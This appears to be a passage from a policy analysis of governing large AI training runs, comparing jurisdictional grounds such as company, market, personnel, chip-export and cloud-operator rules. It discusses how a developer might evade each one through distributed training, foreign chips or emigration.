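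Even this would miss clusters too small to report. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller ones, or having internet providers look for suspicious traffic. A memory limit should work against DiLoCo, where each site needs room for the whole model, but less well against Agora, which divides the model between contributors. Monitoring smaller clusters would be more intrusive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports Mueller's more sceptical view that governing AI computing would require total control over distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. The evidence so far is against him for runs of F's size, because nobody has come close to 10^26 FLOP without large data centers.

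### Which grounds work together

Company and market rules complement each other best, because a company rule covers a model that F never sells, while a market rule covers foreign developers over whom A has no other authority. Together they mainly miss foreign developers that stay out of A's market.

Having rules on both people and companies also helps A, because one can still apply when F avoids the other. If F hires foreign engineers, A can still punish F, and if F gives up control of the subsidiary, A can still prosecute its own nationals who work there. Both rules fail if the owners and engineers emigrate and change nationality.

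An operator can cut off a customer no matter who made the chips, so authority over the operator helps where chip controls don't apply. Chip controls can still help if the operator's home state does nothing. But a Chinese operator is also more likely than others to use Chinese chips, which would leave the United States with no claim on either ground. In many countries, the same government holds both powers. Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operated 56 percent, by value, of the projects outside the United States with reported AI uses. If Washington decided not to act, neither power would help there.

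Having American rules on both chip sales and rented computing adds less protection than it seems to, because both sets of rules depend on American technology in the chips. F could escape both by using chips made without it.

If the limit applies to each site separately, splitting a run weakens territorial rules, chip controls and rules on rented computing, because each host, seller and operator deals with only part of the run. Rules on F, its engineers and its sales still apply to the whole run. In this example, A is mainly responsible for enforcing those three, so they would be of little use against a split run that A itself had ordered.
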